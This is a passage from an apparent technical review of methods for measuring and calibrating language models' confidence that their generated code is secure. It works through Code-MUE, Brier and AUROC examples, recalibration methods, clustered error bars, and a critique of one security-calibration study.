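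Code-MUE therefore compares what the programs do. The model writes N programs for a task, and the method runs all of them on the same K inputs. Half of the inputs are boundary cases such as zero or an empty string, and a language model proposes the other half as examples of typical use. Nobody needs to know the correct outputs. For each pair of programs, the agreement is the share of inputs on which both return the same value or fail with the same type of error. Code-MUE puts these shares in an N × N table, divides the table by N and computes its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N, which add up to 1 and roughly give the sizes of the groups of programs that behave alike. The uncertainty score is

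U = −Σ λₖ · log λₖ / log N

If 100 programs all behave identically, one eigenvalue is 1 and U is 0. If they split into two equal groups, with identical behavior within each group and no agreement between the groups, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and U is 0.15. If no two programs ever agree, U is 1.

Even when this signal measures agreement perfectly, it can miss insecure code, because a model can make the same mistake every time. If the model omits the same security check from every program, the programs all behave alike and U is 0, just as it would be if they all included the check.

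It can also miss real disagreement. Suppose 50 of the 100 programs build the customer query by concatenation and 50 use a prepared statement. If the test inputs are only ordinary names and an empty string, all 100 programs return the same records, so U is again 0. If one of 20 inputs were `' OR '1'='1`, the two groups would disagree only on that input. The eigenvalues would then be 0.975 and 0.025, and U would be about 0.03. The score would still indicate near-complete certainty even though half of the programs are open to attack. A version for security would need mostly attack inputs, and choosing them amounts to writing exploit tests.

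*Code Is More Than Text* tries two other forms of agreement. In one, the model writes ten plans in plain language, and the method compares their steps. Every plan for the customer lookup would probably include "query the database for the name", and few would mention how to build the query, the step where the vulnerability arises. In the other, the model writes ten tests, and the confidence is the share of them that its program passes. The insecure lookup would pass ordinary tests, and a model that did not think of an attack while writing the function may not think of it while writing the tests.

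Sampling is expensive. Ren and colleagues took 100 samples per problem, which required about 500,000 calls to commercial models. Sampling also gives only one score per task, so all 100 programs get the same confidence, including any that differ from the rest.

Siddiq and colleagues include a "sampling-based consistency" score that looks similar but comes from security test results rather than from the model. They generate 20 programs per task, run the security tests on them, and use the share that pass as each program's confidence. As they acknowledge, this score is perfectly calibrated for each task by construction. It could not help a developer, who would need the test results to compute it.

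### How the signals perform on functional correctness

The earliest broad comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. Spiess and colleagues wrote it in 2024 and presented it at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups programs by confidence and averages the distance between each group's confidence and its share of correct programs. For GPT-3.5 the errors were:

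| | Completing one line | HumanEval functions | MBPP functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of programs correct | 33% | 65% | 72% |
| ECE, average token probability | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| ECE, product of token probabilities | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| ECE, true or false (normalised) | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| ECE, verbalised confidence | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Average token probability seems to improve from left to right mostly because the tasks got easier. If all of its error was overconfidence, its mean was about 0.79, 0.88 and 0.86 in the three columns, while the share of correct programs more than doubled. The product of the token probabilities is underconfident instead. On whole functions, its error nearly equals the share of correct programs, as expected of a score that falls to almost zero on anything long.

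ECE does not measure discrimination, so Spiess and colleagues also report a skill score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster who always states the average success rate scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one who does worse than always stating the average gets a negative score. They then recalibrated each signal by fitting a curve on labelled examples that maps raw confidence to observed frequency. This removes most of the overconfidence but keeps any ability the signal has to separate good programs from bad. GPT-3.5's verbalised confidence showed almost no such ability, with recalibrated skill scores of 0.00, −0.05 and 0.02 in the three columns. The normalised true-or-false question reached 0.14 on HumanEval and 0.11 on MBPP, but 0.00 on line completion.

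On line completion, showing the model similar past cases helped most. Before asking GPT-3.5 about a new line, Spiess and colleagues showed it five earlier completions and whether each had been correct. When the completions were similar to the new one, the skill score rose from −0.15 to 0.08, and to 0.15 after recalibration. When they were chosen at random, the score fell from −0.15 to −0.29.

Campos and colleagues also measured calibration, using newer models. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 write ten programs for each problem in three benchmarks, 171,420 in all, and ran the benchmarks' tests on them. Raw average token probability had negative skill, meaning that a constant would have been a better forecast, in all eight combinations of model and benchmark that they report. The scores ranged from −0.08 to −2.07.

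Their models write some reasoning before the code, and including it in the average improved calibration. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, the ECE was 0.29 when averaging over the whole output and 0.34 when averaging over only the code.

Fitting one recalibration curve for all programs raised the skill to between 0.06 and 0.38. The paper's main proposal, multicalibration, corrects the score separately for programs grouped by language, length and complexity. The best multicalibration method reached 0.10 to 0.76. The highest figure, from GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, may overstate how well the method works, because that model failed mainly by producing no runnable code, and a missing program is easy to recognise by its length.

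The results by language show why the groups matter. Qwen3-Coder's raw scores on one multilingual benchmark were off by about 25 percentage points for Python and 75 for Rust (root-mean-square gaps, calculated from the published squared errors). Fitting a single curve for all languages still left a gap of 50 points for Rust. Types of weakness could matter in the same way for security. Veracode's pass rates were far higher for SQL injection than for log injection, so a score could be about right on average but badly wrong for each.

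*Code Is More Than Text* measures only discrimination. Its confidence scores rank programs but can't be read as probabilities, so it reports neither ECE nor skill. It uses the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaged over four Python benchmarks, the five-highest-entropies score had an AUROC of 0.73 on Qwen3-14B but only 0.59 on DeepSeek-Coder-V2. On C++, Java, Go and JavaScript with Qwen3-Coder-30B, its AUROC was 0.63 to 0.69, compared with 0.50 to 0.59 for average token probability.

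Combining entropy with the plans and the self-written tests scored 0.776 on average over five models, compared with 0.696 for the strongest existing method. Most of that may come from the tests. In the one case where the paper removed each ingredient in turn, removing the tests lowered the score by 13 points, while removing entropy lowered it by 0.2 points. This is discouraging for security because the tests are the ingredient that would need the most change to detect vulnerabilities.

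Ren and colleagues' results also concern only discrimination, and they state that measuring uncertainty and calibrating it are separate problems. They tested eight models on writing, completing, repairing and translating code. The correlation between Code-MUE's uncertainty and correctness reached −0.98 in the best case, and the AUROC exceeded 0.85 on several benchmarks. But for the AUROC they counted a task as solved if at least one of the 100 programs passed its tests, even if the other 99 failed. A developer who receives one program wants to know whether that program is correct.

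Other comparisons give more mixed results. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tested five methods on three small code models. A version of the true-or-false question that draws on several samples correlated best with correctness, while token entropy and verbalised confidence correlated only weakly. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) does measure calibration, and it estimates confidence for individual lines and tokens. Repeated sampling gave recalibrated skill scores of 0.19 for lines and 0.17 for tokens on the benchmark the paper describes as most realistic, but did worse on others.

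*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* used more than 24 million interactions in programmers' editors and found that a general recalibration curve did not consistently make confidence more useful. It measured confidence against whether developers accepted the code. Acceptance is a doubtful measure of security, since developers may well accept insecure code that works.

These results may not hold for security, so they need to be tested there. Models often fail functional tests because the problem is hard, and hard problems should produce uncertain tokens and conflicting solutions. But a customer lookup is easy, and a model can write the insecure version fluently and in the same way every time. Any signal based on token uncertainty or disagreement between solutions would then indicate high confidence. The only direct test so far supports this concern, at least for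 token probability, which Siddiq and colleagues found to be severely overconfident when compared with security labels.

### Wording the question

When a confidence score comes from asking the model, the wording of the question determines what the probability refers to. Spiess and colleagues say that their prompts surely affected their findings.

Researchers should ask about security and function separately, because a single question about whether the code is "good" doesn't specify how to weigh them. Siddiq and colleagues ask separately, and their security question adds "Assuming the code passes functional tests" to keep the two answers from influencing each other. With that phrase, the security answer estimates the conditional secure rate, so researchers have to multiply it by the functional confidence to get a probability for the joint label. For example, a confidence of 0.6 for function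 and 0.8 for security, given that the program works, implies a 0.48 chance of both. Siddiq and colleagues instead compare the security answer directly with the joint label. In this example, that comparison would make the model look overconfident by 32 points even if both its answers were exactly right.

The question should also state the threat: who the attacker is, what they control and what would count as harm. Otherwise one model may rate the lookup's resistance to injection while another worries about whether the database password is strong. For programs like the lookup, the question could read:

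> Assume that the function below passes its functional tests. An attacker can choose any text for `name` but cannot change the code or the database. Give the probability that no such text lets the attacker read or change records other than those stored under that name. Reply only with a JSON object of the form {"p_secure": a number from 0 to 1}.

Stating the threat also gives the model a hint. GPT-4o found the flawed redirect in Firouzi and Ghafari's example only after they mentioned the type of risk. A confidence score obtained with the hint may therefore be better than what a developer would get from a general question, so researchers who want to describe ordinary use should ask both ways.

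A fixed format makes the answers comparable. It should specify the range, whether the number is the probability that the code is secure or that it is vulnerable, and whether the reasoning comes before the number. Some replies will still contain no usable number, and Spiess and colleagues needed extra code to handle these. A study should report how many there were, because dropping them could remove the programs that were hardest for the model to judge.

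Finally, the prompt must not reveal whether the code is secure. It should leave out scanner warnings and exploit test results, as well as file names like `vulnerable_lookup.py` and task titles that name the weakness. The wording of the question can also reveal the answer. One of the repair prompts that Siddiq and colleagues use begins by telling the model that the code is insecure, which is reasonable when asking for a repair but would invalidate a request for a probability. Labelled examples of other programs are acceptable, as in the experiment with five past completions, provided that none of them is another attempt at the same task. Otherwise, the model could give the code a low rating just by copying the "insecure" label from a nearly identical program.

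## Comparing confidence with outcomes

Once every program has a confidence score and a security label, researchers can measure how well the two agree. The common measures can give opposite verdicts on the same data. Take an invented set of 100 programs, each for a different task, to which a model gave only three different scores:

| Confidence | Programs | Secure | Insecure | Secure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
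| 0.9 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| All (mean 0.72) | 100 | 31 | 69 | 31% |

The model is overconfident at every level, but programs with higher scores are secure more often.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed secure rate on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The example has points at (0.9, 0.4), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1), which are 50, 40 and 20 percentage points below the diagonal. A good diagram shows how many programs each point represents, because a point based on three programs can land far from the diagonal by chance.

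Real scores usually take many values, so researchers first group the programs into bins by score. Siddiq and colleagues use ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), a study of general question answering, uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers. If a model rates almost everything between 0.8 and 0.95, equal-width bins put most of the scores in two bins and leave the others nearly empty. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this, but a single bin may then combine very different scores.

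### Expected calibration error and the overconfidence gap

The ECE condenses the diagram into one number. If bin b holds n_b of the N programs, with mean confidence c_b and secure rate s_b, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |s_b − c_b|, summed over the bins.

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.41.

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus the overall secure rate,

gap = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − Sᵢ), summed over the programs,

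or 0.72 − 0.31 = 0.41. It equals the ECE here because every error is in the same direction. The gap alone can miss serious errors. If a model rated 50 programs 0.9 and another 50 programs 0.1, and half of each group were secure, the gap would be 0 and the ECE 0.4.

The ECE has the opposite problem in small samples, where chance alone makes it positive. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and each bin contains ten independent programs, each with a 50% chance of being secure. The observed rate in a bin will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average, so the ECE will be about 0.12. A study that reports an ECE should therefore also report the number of programs in each bin.

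### The Brier score and the constant forecast

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − Sᵢ)².

A secure program rated 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and an insecure one adds 0.81. The programs rated 0.9 add 24.5 in total, those rated 0.7 add 11.1 and those rated 0.3 add 2.6. Dividing the sum of 38.2 by the 100 programs gives a score of 0.382. The expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. For a program with a 40% chance of being secure, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.49, while a forecast of 0.4 has one of 0.24.

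The model's Brier score of 0.382 is much worse than the 0.214 (0.31 × 0.69) that a forecaster would get by always answering 0.31, the overall secure rate. That constant forecast also has an ECE of 0, even though it can't show anyone which program to review. Every study of security calibration should report this baseline, because a low ECE proves very little without it. A model that can't beat the baseline's Brier score is less useful to a developer than a single published average.

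The skill score makes the comparison explicit:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score) / (constant forecast's Brier score).

The model's skill score is 1 − 0.382/0.214, or −0.79. Good forecasters can have modest skill scores. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the website FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions.

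Brier scores from benchmarks with different secure rates aren't comparable, because the constant forecast scores better as outcomes become more lopsided. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) provides an example from functional correctness. Only 6.5% of CodeLlama's programs passed on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. After recalibration, the model's average token probability had a Brier score of 0.061, close to the ideal of 0, but its skill was 0.001, so it barely improved on the constant forecast.

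### Ranking secure programs above insecure ones

The AUROC measures discrimination alone. It compares pairs of one secure and one insecure program, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_secure > c_insecure) + ½ · P(c_secure = c_insecure).

The example contains 31 × 69 = 2,139 such pairs. The secure program has the higher score in 942 of them, and 825 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (942 + 412.5) / 2,139, or about 0.63. Ties matter here because the model uses only three scores. They may also matter for models that state their confidence, since these may mostly use a few round numbers.

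Models with similar AUROCs can have very different ECEs. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.83 for GLM4-9B and 0.80 for Gemma3-12B, so the two models ranked their answers about equally well. But GLM4-9B was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.016 compared with 0.181 for Gemma3-12B.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident in incorrect programs than in correct ones. When Rathnasuriya and Yang sorted CodeLlama's BigCodeBench programs by average token probability, none of the programs in the top quarter passed their tests. A developer who accepted only the programs with the highest confidence would have done worse than one who chose at random.

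### False trust and high-confidence failure

Two other measures cover only programs with a confidence rating at or above a threshold, usually 0.8, where a developer is most likely to skip the review. Both have the same numerator, the number of insecure programs in that group.

- false trust rate = (insecure programs rated ≥ 0.8) / (all programs)
- high-confidence failure rate = (insecure programs rated ≥ 0.8) / (all programs rated ≥ 0.8)

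In the example, 30 insecure programs have a score of 0.9, so the false trust rate is 30 / 100 = 30% and the high-confidence failure rate is 30 / 50 = 60%. A developer who receives a program rated 0.9 needs the 60% figure, while a company measuring how much of its generated code is both insecure and highly rated needs the 30% figure. Under the joint label, both rates also count programs that are secure but broken.

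The false trust rate is the high-confidence failure rate multiplied by the share of programs above the threshold, so a model can lower it just by giving fewer high scores. If a model rated five of 100 programs above 0.8 and all five were insecure, its false trust rate would be only 5%, even though every high rating was wrong. The rate can't exceed the share of insecure programs. Siddiq and colleagues report values above that limit in one table, so the table must use a different denominator from their definition, presumably the number of highly rated programs.

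Research on classifiers that may decline to answer uses the same two quantities. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk as the average loss on accepted answers and coverage as the share of answers accepted. For averages over all possible thresholds, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends generalized risk, which, like the false trust rate, divides by the total number of answers, because selective risk gives too much weight to a few failures at the top of the ranking, where few answers have been accepted.

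Any measure that uses a threshold can change sharply when the scores change only slightly. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on mathematics problems in which recalibration lowered a model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. With a threshold of 0.9, the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. Studies should therefore report such measures at several thresholds.

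### Recalibrating the example

Recalibrating the invented set to its observed secure rates turns 0.9 into 0.4, 0.7 into 0.3 and 0.3 into 0.1.

| | Model's scores | Always 0.31 | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.382 | 0.214 | 0.201 |
| Skill | −0.79 | 0 | 0.06 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| False trust rate | 30% | 0% | 0% |
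| High-confidence failure rate | 60% | undefined | undefined |

The Brier score falls by 0.181, but giving every program the overall secure rate of 0.31 would have lowered it by 0.168. The model's scores account for only the remaining 0.013. The AUROC doesn't change because the programs stay in the same order. False trust falls to zero only because no program's confidence now reaches 0.8.

Real code models can gain even less. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems, Rathnasuriya and Yang lowered the Brier score of average token probability from 0.459 to 0.248, but the skill after recalibration was only 0.001. Spiess and colleagues call the extreme case bucket collapse, where recalibration moves a score with no information about correctness to the base rate and its ECE falls almost to zero. Recalibration lowered the average ECE across all their experiments from 0.32 to 0.03,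 so they leave out the ECE of any recalibrated score with a skill below 0.05. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found the same collapse when models revise existing code, and reports both the ECE and the number of bins the scores occupy.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

When scores take many values, researchers have to fit a curve. Platt scaling fits a logistic one,

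p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b))), where z = log(c / (1 − c)),

and chooses a and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. (Some studies use log c for z.) The number b shifts all the scores up or down, and a stretches or compresses them. For the 100 programs, the best values are about a = 0.52 and b = −1.49, which turn 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.41, 0.26 and 0.13. The Brier score is 0.202, almost as good as with the exact group rates.

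*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling, an even simpler method, was surprisingly effective for classifiers, often more so than any other method. For a single yes-or-no probability, it is equivalent to Platt scaling without b, so it can move a score of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below 0.5. In the example, where the secure rate is 31%, the best it can do is turn every score into 0.5. This gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is worse than that of the constant forecast.

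Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower probability. It starts from the observed rates and merges neighbouring groups that break this rule. In the example, the rates already rise with confidence, so it leaves them at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If 15 of the 30 programs rated 0.7 had been secure instead of nine, their rate would have been 50%, above the 40% for programs rated 0.9. Isotonic regression would then have merged the two groups and given all 80 programs a probability of 35/80, or about 0.44.

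This flexibility makes it easy to overfit. If the five programs with the highest scores all happen to be secure, isotonic regression gives that score range a probability of 1. In the CodeLlama experiment, its skill on held-out programs was −0.020, slightly worse than a constant forecast. Platt scaling needs less data, but Spiess and colleagues found that it could still need more than 64 labelled examples to achieve positive skill, and results kept improving as the number of examples rose into the hundreds.

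### Fitting on some tasks and testing on others

The recalibrated scores in the example look better than they should because the same 100 labels were used to fit and test them. A fair test needs new programs from new tasks. Suppose a model writes 20 customer lookups, all insecure and all rated near 0.87. If ten go into the fitting data and ten into the test data, a flexible curve can map scores near 0.87 to "insecure" and classify the ten test programs correctly. That mapping is specific to one task and will not carry over to others.

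Siddiq and colleagues fit their calibrators on 50 tasks and test them on 50 others. This split is particularly important for their security calibrator because it also takes counts of 16 risky code patterns, such as `pickle` and `eval`, and those counts could be almost enough to identify the task.

Even a correct split doesn't help if the secure rate differs when developers use the score. By Bayes' rule,

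odds of secure, given the score = (overall odds of secure) × (likelihood ratio of the score).

In the example, 20 of the 31 secure programs and 30 of the 69 insecure ones have a score of 0.9, so that score has a likelihood ratio of 1.48. With 31% of programs secure, a program with a score of 0.9 has a 40% chance of being secure. If the likelihood ratio stayed the same, that chance would be 71% at a secure rate of 62%, the average in Veracode's latest report, and 14% at a secure rate of 10%. The fitted curve would return 40% in all three cases. Researchers who know the new secure rate could correct for this by adjusting b, but the likelihood ratio may also change with the tasks or the model.

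Spiess and colleagues tested such transfers between tasks for functional correctness. When they fitted Platt scaling on one set of function-writing problems and applied it to another, skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. When they fitted it to the product of token probabilities on single-line completions and applied it to whole functions, skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Success rates differed a lot between those last two tasks, and the difference in code length probably also contributed to the worse results.

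### What a calibrated score can hide

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated on the right tasks and still hide a predictable failure. Dey and colleagues imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. 80% of the answers are correct, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, but a reader could identify the wrong answers by checking whether the question involves converting time. The same problem would arise in security if a model gave every program a confidence of 0.8, 80% of the programs were secure, and the rest all allowed log injection.

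They split the expected squared error into three parts:

squared error = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error.

Mapping error is the part that recalibration can remove, which is 0.181 in the 100-program example. The other 0.201 is noise or hidden information, and we can't tell how much is each from the scores and labels alone. If every insecure program had the same recognisable weakness, and no secure program had it, all 0.201 would be hidden information.

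In experiments on yes-or-no reading questions, Dey and colleagues trained a predictor that also used the model's hidden states. Using its predictions to adjust the original score raised the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for each of four models. These losses are comparable to the 0.013 benefit from the score in the invented example. The experiments used general questions, so they don't show how much a security score leaves out.

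Researchers can find such failures by testing whether the differences between label and confidence vary with some feature of the program. For security, the obvious feature is the type of weakness. A separate reliability diagram for each type would reveal the log injection failures, since confidence would be 0.8 and the secure rate zero.

### Error bars when a task has many samples

Studies often generate many programs per task. Siddiq and colleagues generated 20 at each temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). These programs aren't independent observations, because if a prompt leads the model to build a query by concatenating strings once, it will probably do so again.

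A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model evaluation, shows how much this matters. With n programs per task, and a correlation ρ between the labels of two programs for the same task, the variance of an average grows by the factor

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

The published data allow a rough estimate of ρ. For GPT-4o-mini at the highest temperature, the sampling-based score, which assigns each program its task's pass rate, had a Brier score of 0.03. This equals the variance of the labels within tasks. Their total variance was about 0.107, so ρ is about 0.7 and the design effect is about 14. The 2,000 programs therefore estimate the secure rate about as precisely as 140 independent ones would, and a standard error that treats all 2,000 as independent would be nearly four times too small.

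*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a similar problem in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The paper also shows why extra samples per task soon stop helping. In an example where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, taking 20 samples per task instead of one cuts the variance by 63%, and taking infinitely many would cut it by 67%. Narrowing the error bars further requires more tasks.

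For a simple average such as the secure rate or the Brier score, researchers can average the programs within each task and treat each task's average as one observation. ECE and AUROC are not simple averages, so researchers need a bootstrap for them. With 100 tasks, they draw 100 at random with replacement, keep every program from each task drawn, and recalculate the measure, counting a task twice if it is drawn twice. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way. Programs generated for the same task at different temperatures should also stay in the same group.

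To compare two models, the researcher should repeatedly draw the same sample of tasks for both and record the difference each time. Rathnasuriya and Yang did this on the 378 MBPP+ tasks to test whether instruction tuning changed how well average token probability separated passing programs from failing ones. The AUROC changed by −0.01 for OpenCoder (interval −0.09 to 0.07) and by +0.13 for DeepSeek-Coder (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Even with several hundred tasks, an AUROC difference can be uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

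Confidence intervals become unreliable when a study has few tasks. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a common minimum for standard errors that allow for clustering, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas can fail on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. This limits what a study can conclude about individual weaknesses. The 100 tasks that Siddiq and colleagues used cover 45 types of weakness, or about two tasks per type. A reliability diagram for SQL injection alone might contain dozens of programs generated from only two prompts.

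## What the direct study found on single programs

Siddiq and colleagues had three models write programs and estimate how likely each one was to be secure if it worked. They found all three models overconfident. Their figures support this if a program must also work to count as secure, but support it less clearly for the question the models actually answered.

### The tasks and the tests

The study tested three models on 100 Python tasks covering 45 types of weakness. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash are small, fast models, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next is an open-weight coding model with 80 billion parameters. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 36,000 programs. Siddiq and colleagues ran every program in an isolated container with no network access and a ten-second limit.

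The tasks come from *SALLM*, a benchmark by Siddiq, da Silva Santos and colleagues (2023). They collected Python snippets from Stack Overflow (13), the CWE catalogue (36), and the documentation of the scanners CodeQL (35) and Sonar (9), then turned them into prompts that a programmer could answer with code that works but is insecure. Success rates on SALLM are therefore weak evidence about ordinary programming, where most tasks don't carry this risk.

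Each task has an insecure reference program, a functional test and a security test. Neither paper describes a secure reference program like those in CWEval, which would prove that a program can pass both tests.

An example in the 2023 paper illustrates the risk. The prompt asks for a web function at the address `/user_info` that takes a username and returns that user's public GitHub profile. If the program inserts the username into the GitHub address without checking it, an attacker can enter `../user/keys` and make the server fetch a different page. But the functional test, as printed, requests `/github_info` instead of `/user_info`, so a program that follows the prompt would fail. Passing the test also requires network access, because the program has to look up a real GitHub account. Siddiq and colleagues may have fixed both problems before the 2026 study. If they didn't, every program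 for this task failed the joint label, and any confidence above zero counted as overconfidence.

The two papers also describe the security tests in opposite ways. The printed test passes if the program resists the attack, while the 2026 paper describes tests that pass on vulnerable code. Presumably somebody rewrote the tests or reversed the interpretation of their results. A mistake in that step would swap the security labels of all the working programs, so the step is worth checking in the code Siddiq and colleagues published.

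The functional results are suspiciously low. 14.0% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's programs worked, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o-mini's and 54.0% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's. (One passage of the paper gives 6–7% for Qwen, but that matches its rate under the joint label.) In the 2023 paper, GPT-4 solved 49% of the same benchmark at temperature 0, and CodeGen-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, solved 28%. It would be strange for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a much newer and larger coding model, to do half as well as CodeGen-2B.

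Formatting could be part of the reason. In 2023, Siddiq and colleagues found that less than 1% of GPT-4's replies compiled at first, but 89% did after they applied clean-up rules, mainly to remove the explanations around the code. The 2026 paper does not mention these rules. If many of Qwen's programs failed for reasons like this, its apparent overconfidence comes partly from how it was measured.

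### Stated confidence

These are the results for the models' stated confidence, averaged over the six temperatures, with the paper's 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure under the joint label | 14.0% | 16.8% | 6.2% |
| ECE | 0.463 (0.446–0.482) | 0.254 (0.236–0.274) | 0.414 (0.396–0.433) |
| Brier score | 0.377 (0.364–0.390) | 0.258 (0.245–0.272) | 0.368 (0.351–0.386) |
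| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| False trust rate | 33.9% (31.8–35.9%) | 17.5% (15.8–19.2%) | 38.3% (36.2–40.4%) |

The constant forecasts are calculated from the secure rates. The overconfidence gap nearly equals the ECE, so almost all the calibration error is overconfidence. Adding the gap to the secure rate gives mean confidence ratings of about 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.40 for Gemini and 0.47 for Qwen. Changing the temperature had little effect. GPT-4o-mini's ECE, for example, stayed between 0.46 and 0.48.

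The models' Brier scores are much worse than those of the constant forecasts, giving skill scores of about −2.1, −0.8 and −5.3. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25 on any set of programs, which is better than all three models' scores, though only slightly better than Gemini's.

Lowering the ratings to the right average wouldn't be enough. The Brier score splits into two parts,

Brier = gap² + Var(c − S),

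where the second part is the variance of the difference between confidence and label. Subtracting the gap from every rating removes the first part. That leaves 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.20 for each of the other two, which is still worse than a constant forecast. The ratings vary too much for the little they reveal about the outcome. Compressing them as well would help, and they might still rank the programs usefully.

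The paper reports no AUROC or other measure of discrimination, so it doesn't show whether the ratings could help a developer choose which programs to review. Siddiq and colleagues have released their data and scripts, so others could calculate the AUROC.

The false trust rate is the share of all a model's programs that are both insecure and rated 0.8 or above, which is 33.9% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper's discussion wrongly treats this as the share of highly rated programs that are insecure, stating that GPT-4o-mini's programs are insecure about 33% of the time when the model rates them above 0.8. The correct figure must be much larger. Only 14.0% of GPT-4o-mini's programs are secure, so even if the model rated all of those 0.8 or above, 33.9 / (33.9 + 14.0), or 71%, of its highly rated programs would be insecure. The same calculation gives a minimum of 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen. These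 rates count broken programs as insecure, so a developer who ran the functional tests first would probably see lower ones.

The confidence intervals are also too narrow. For GPT-4o-mini's false trust rate, the interval extends two points either way, which is what the standard formula gives for 2,000 independent programs. But the 20 programs for a task are far from independent. If false trust is as strongly correlated within tasks as the security labels are, the interval should run from about 26% to 42%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen would then be indistinguishable on this measure, while Gemini would probably still be better. (The paper says that the Brier intervals of the three models don't overlap, but those of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen do.)

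Results also depend heavily on which tasks are in the sample. For a repair experiment, Siddiq and colleagues set aside 50 of the 100 tasks at random. GPT-4o-mini's secure rate was 6.9% on those 50 and 14.0% on all 100, so it must have been about 21% on the other 50, three times as high.

### Other ways of measuring confidence

Token probability did much worse than stated confidence. Its ECE was about 0.80 for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and its mean was between 0.91 and 0.98. At temperature 0, 83.5% of Gemini's programs were insecure, and all of them scored 0.8 or above. A developer who reviewed only programs that scored below 0.8 would have found none of the insecure ones.

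Recalibration could correct the level of these scores if they tended to rank secure programs above insecure ones. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 63,684 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks. Average token log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.61 for security, partly because models repeat their mistakes. For 86% of the insecure working programs, the model's other samples for the same task were all insecure too.

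The sampling-based score in the study by Siddiq and colleagues had an ECE of almost zero. The score comes from the test results themselves, so its low ECE isn't evidence of how well the models judge their code.

Its Brier score of 0.00 to 0.03 is more informative, because it shows how well a forecaster could do by knowing only how often the model succeeds on each task. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model gets wrong, rather than which of its attempts at one task will fail. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern among working programs, where the task explained 57% of the variation in security and the choice of model explained 6%. A model could greatly improve its ratings just by recognising the kinds of task on which it usually writes insecure code.

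When the models had to list possible vulnerabilities before giving a number, the overconfidence gap depended strongly on temperature:

| Temperature | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

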